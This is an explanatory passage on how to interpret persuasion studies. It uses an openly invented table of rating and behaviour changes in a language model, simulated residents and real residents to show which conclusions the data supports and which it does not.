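Suppose two persuaders, A and B, argue that a city should ban gas-powered leaf blowers. They each try to persuade a language model answering as itself, simulated residents and real residents, who all rate their agreement with the claim from 1 to 5. Real residents can sign a petition, simulated residents say whether they sign it, and the model chooses between a tool that files a comment for the ban and one that files a comment against it. The figures are invented, and each is the change after persuasion minus the change after a neutral conversation. The margins of error are 0.1 points for ratings and 3 percentage points for behavior.

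| Persuadee (invented data) | Persuader | Rating change (points) | Change in signing or choosing the supportive tool (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as itself | A | +1.4 | +4 |
| The model as itself | B | +0.6 | +5 |
| Simulated residents | A | +0.9 | +32 |
| Simulated residents | B | +0.4 | +15 |
| Real residents | A | +0.4 | +6 |
| Real residents | B | +0.1 | +14 |

With the last column covered, a researcher could write the following sentences:

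- "Persuader A raised the model's agreement rating by 0.8 points more than persuader B did."
- "The model's ratings put the two persuaders in the same order as real residents' ratings did." (Two persuaders are too few to show that this would hold for others.)
- "Simulated residents' ratings rose about twice as far as real residents' ratings, or more."

Other sentences need the last column, and in this table it contradicts them:

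| Sentence that the ratings seem to support | What the behavior shows |
|---|---|
| "A had more influence than B on what the model does" | The model's choices changed about equally after both |
| "A campaign that wants signatures should use A" | B gained more than twice as many signatures from real residents |
| "B had almost no effect on residents" | B increased signing by 14 points, perhaps among people who already supported the ban |
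| "The simulation shows which persuader will get residents to sign" | Simulated residents signed more often after A, and real residents after B |

The first of these sentences can be checked against the model's own behavior alone, but checking the others requires real residents' signatures, however many simulated ones are collected.

Even the full table doesn't show that residents signed because A changed their minds. The 6-point rise in signing could have come entirely from people whose ratings didn't change. Even if the same people changed on both measures, the conversation could have caused each change separately.
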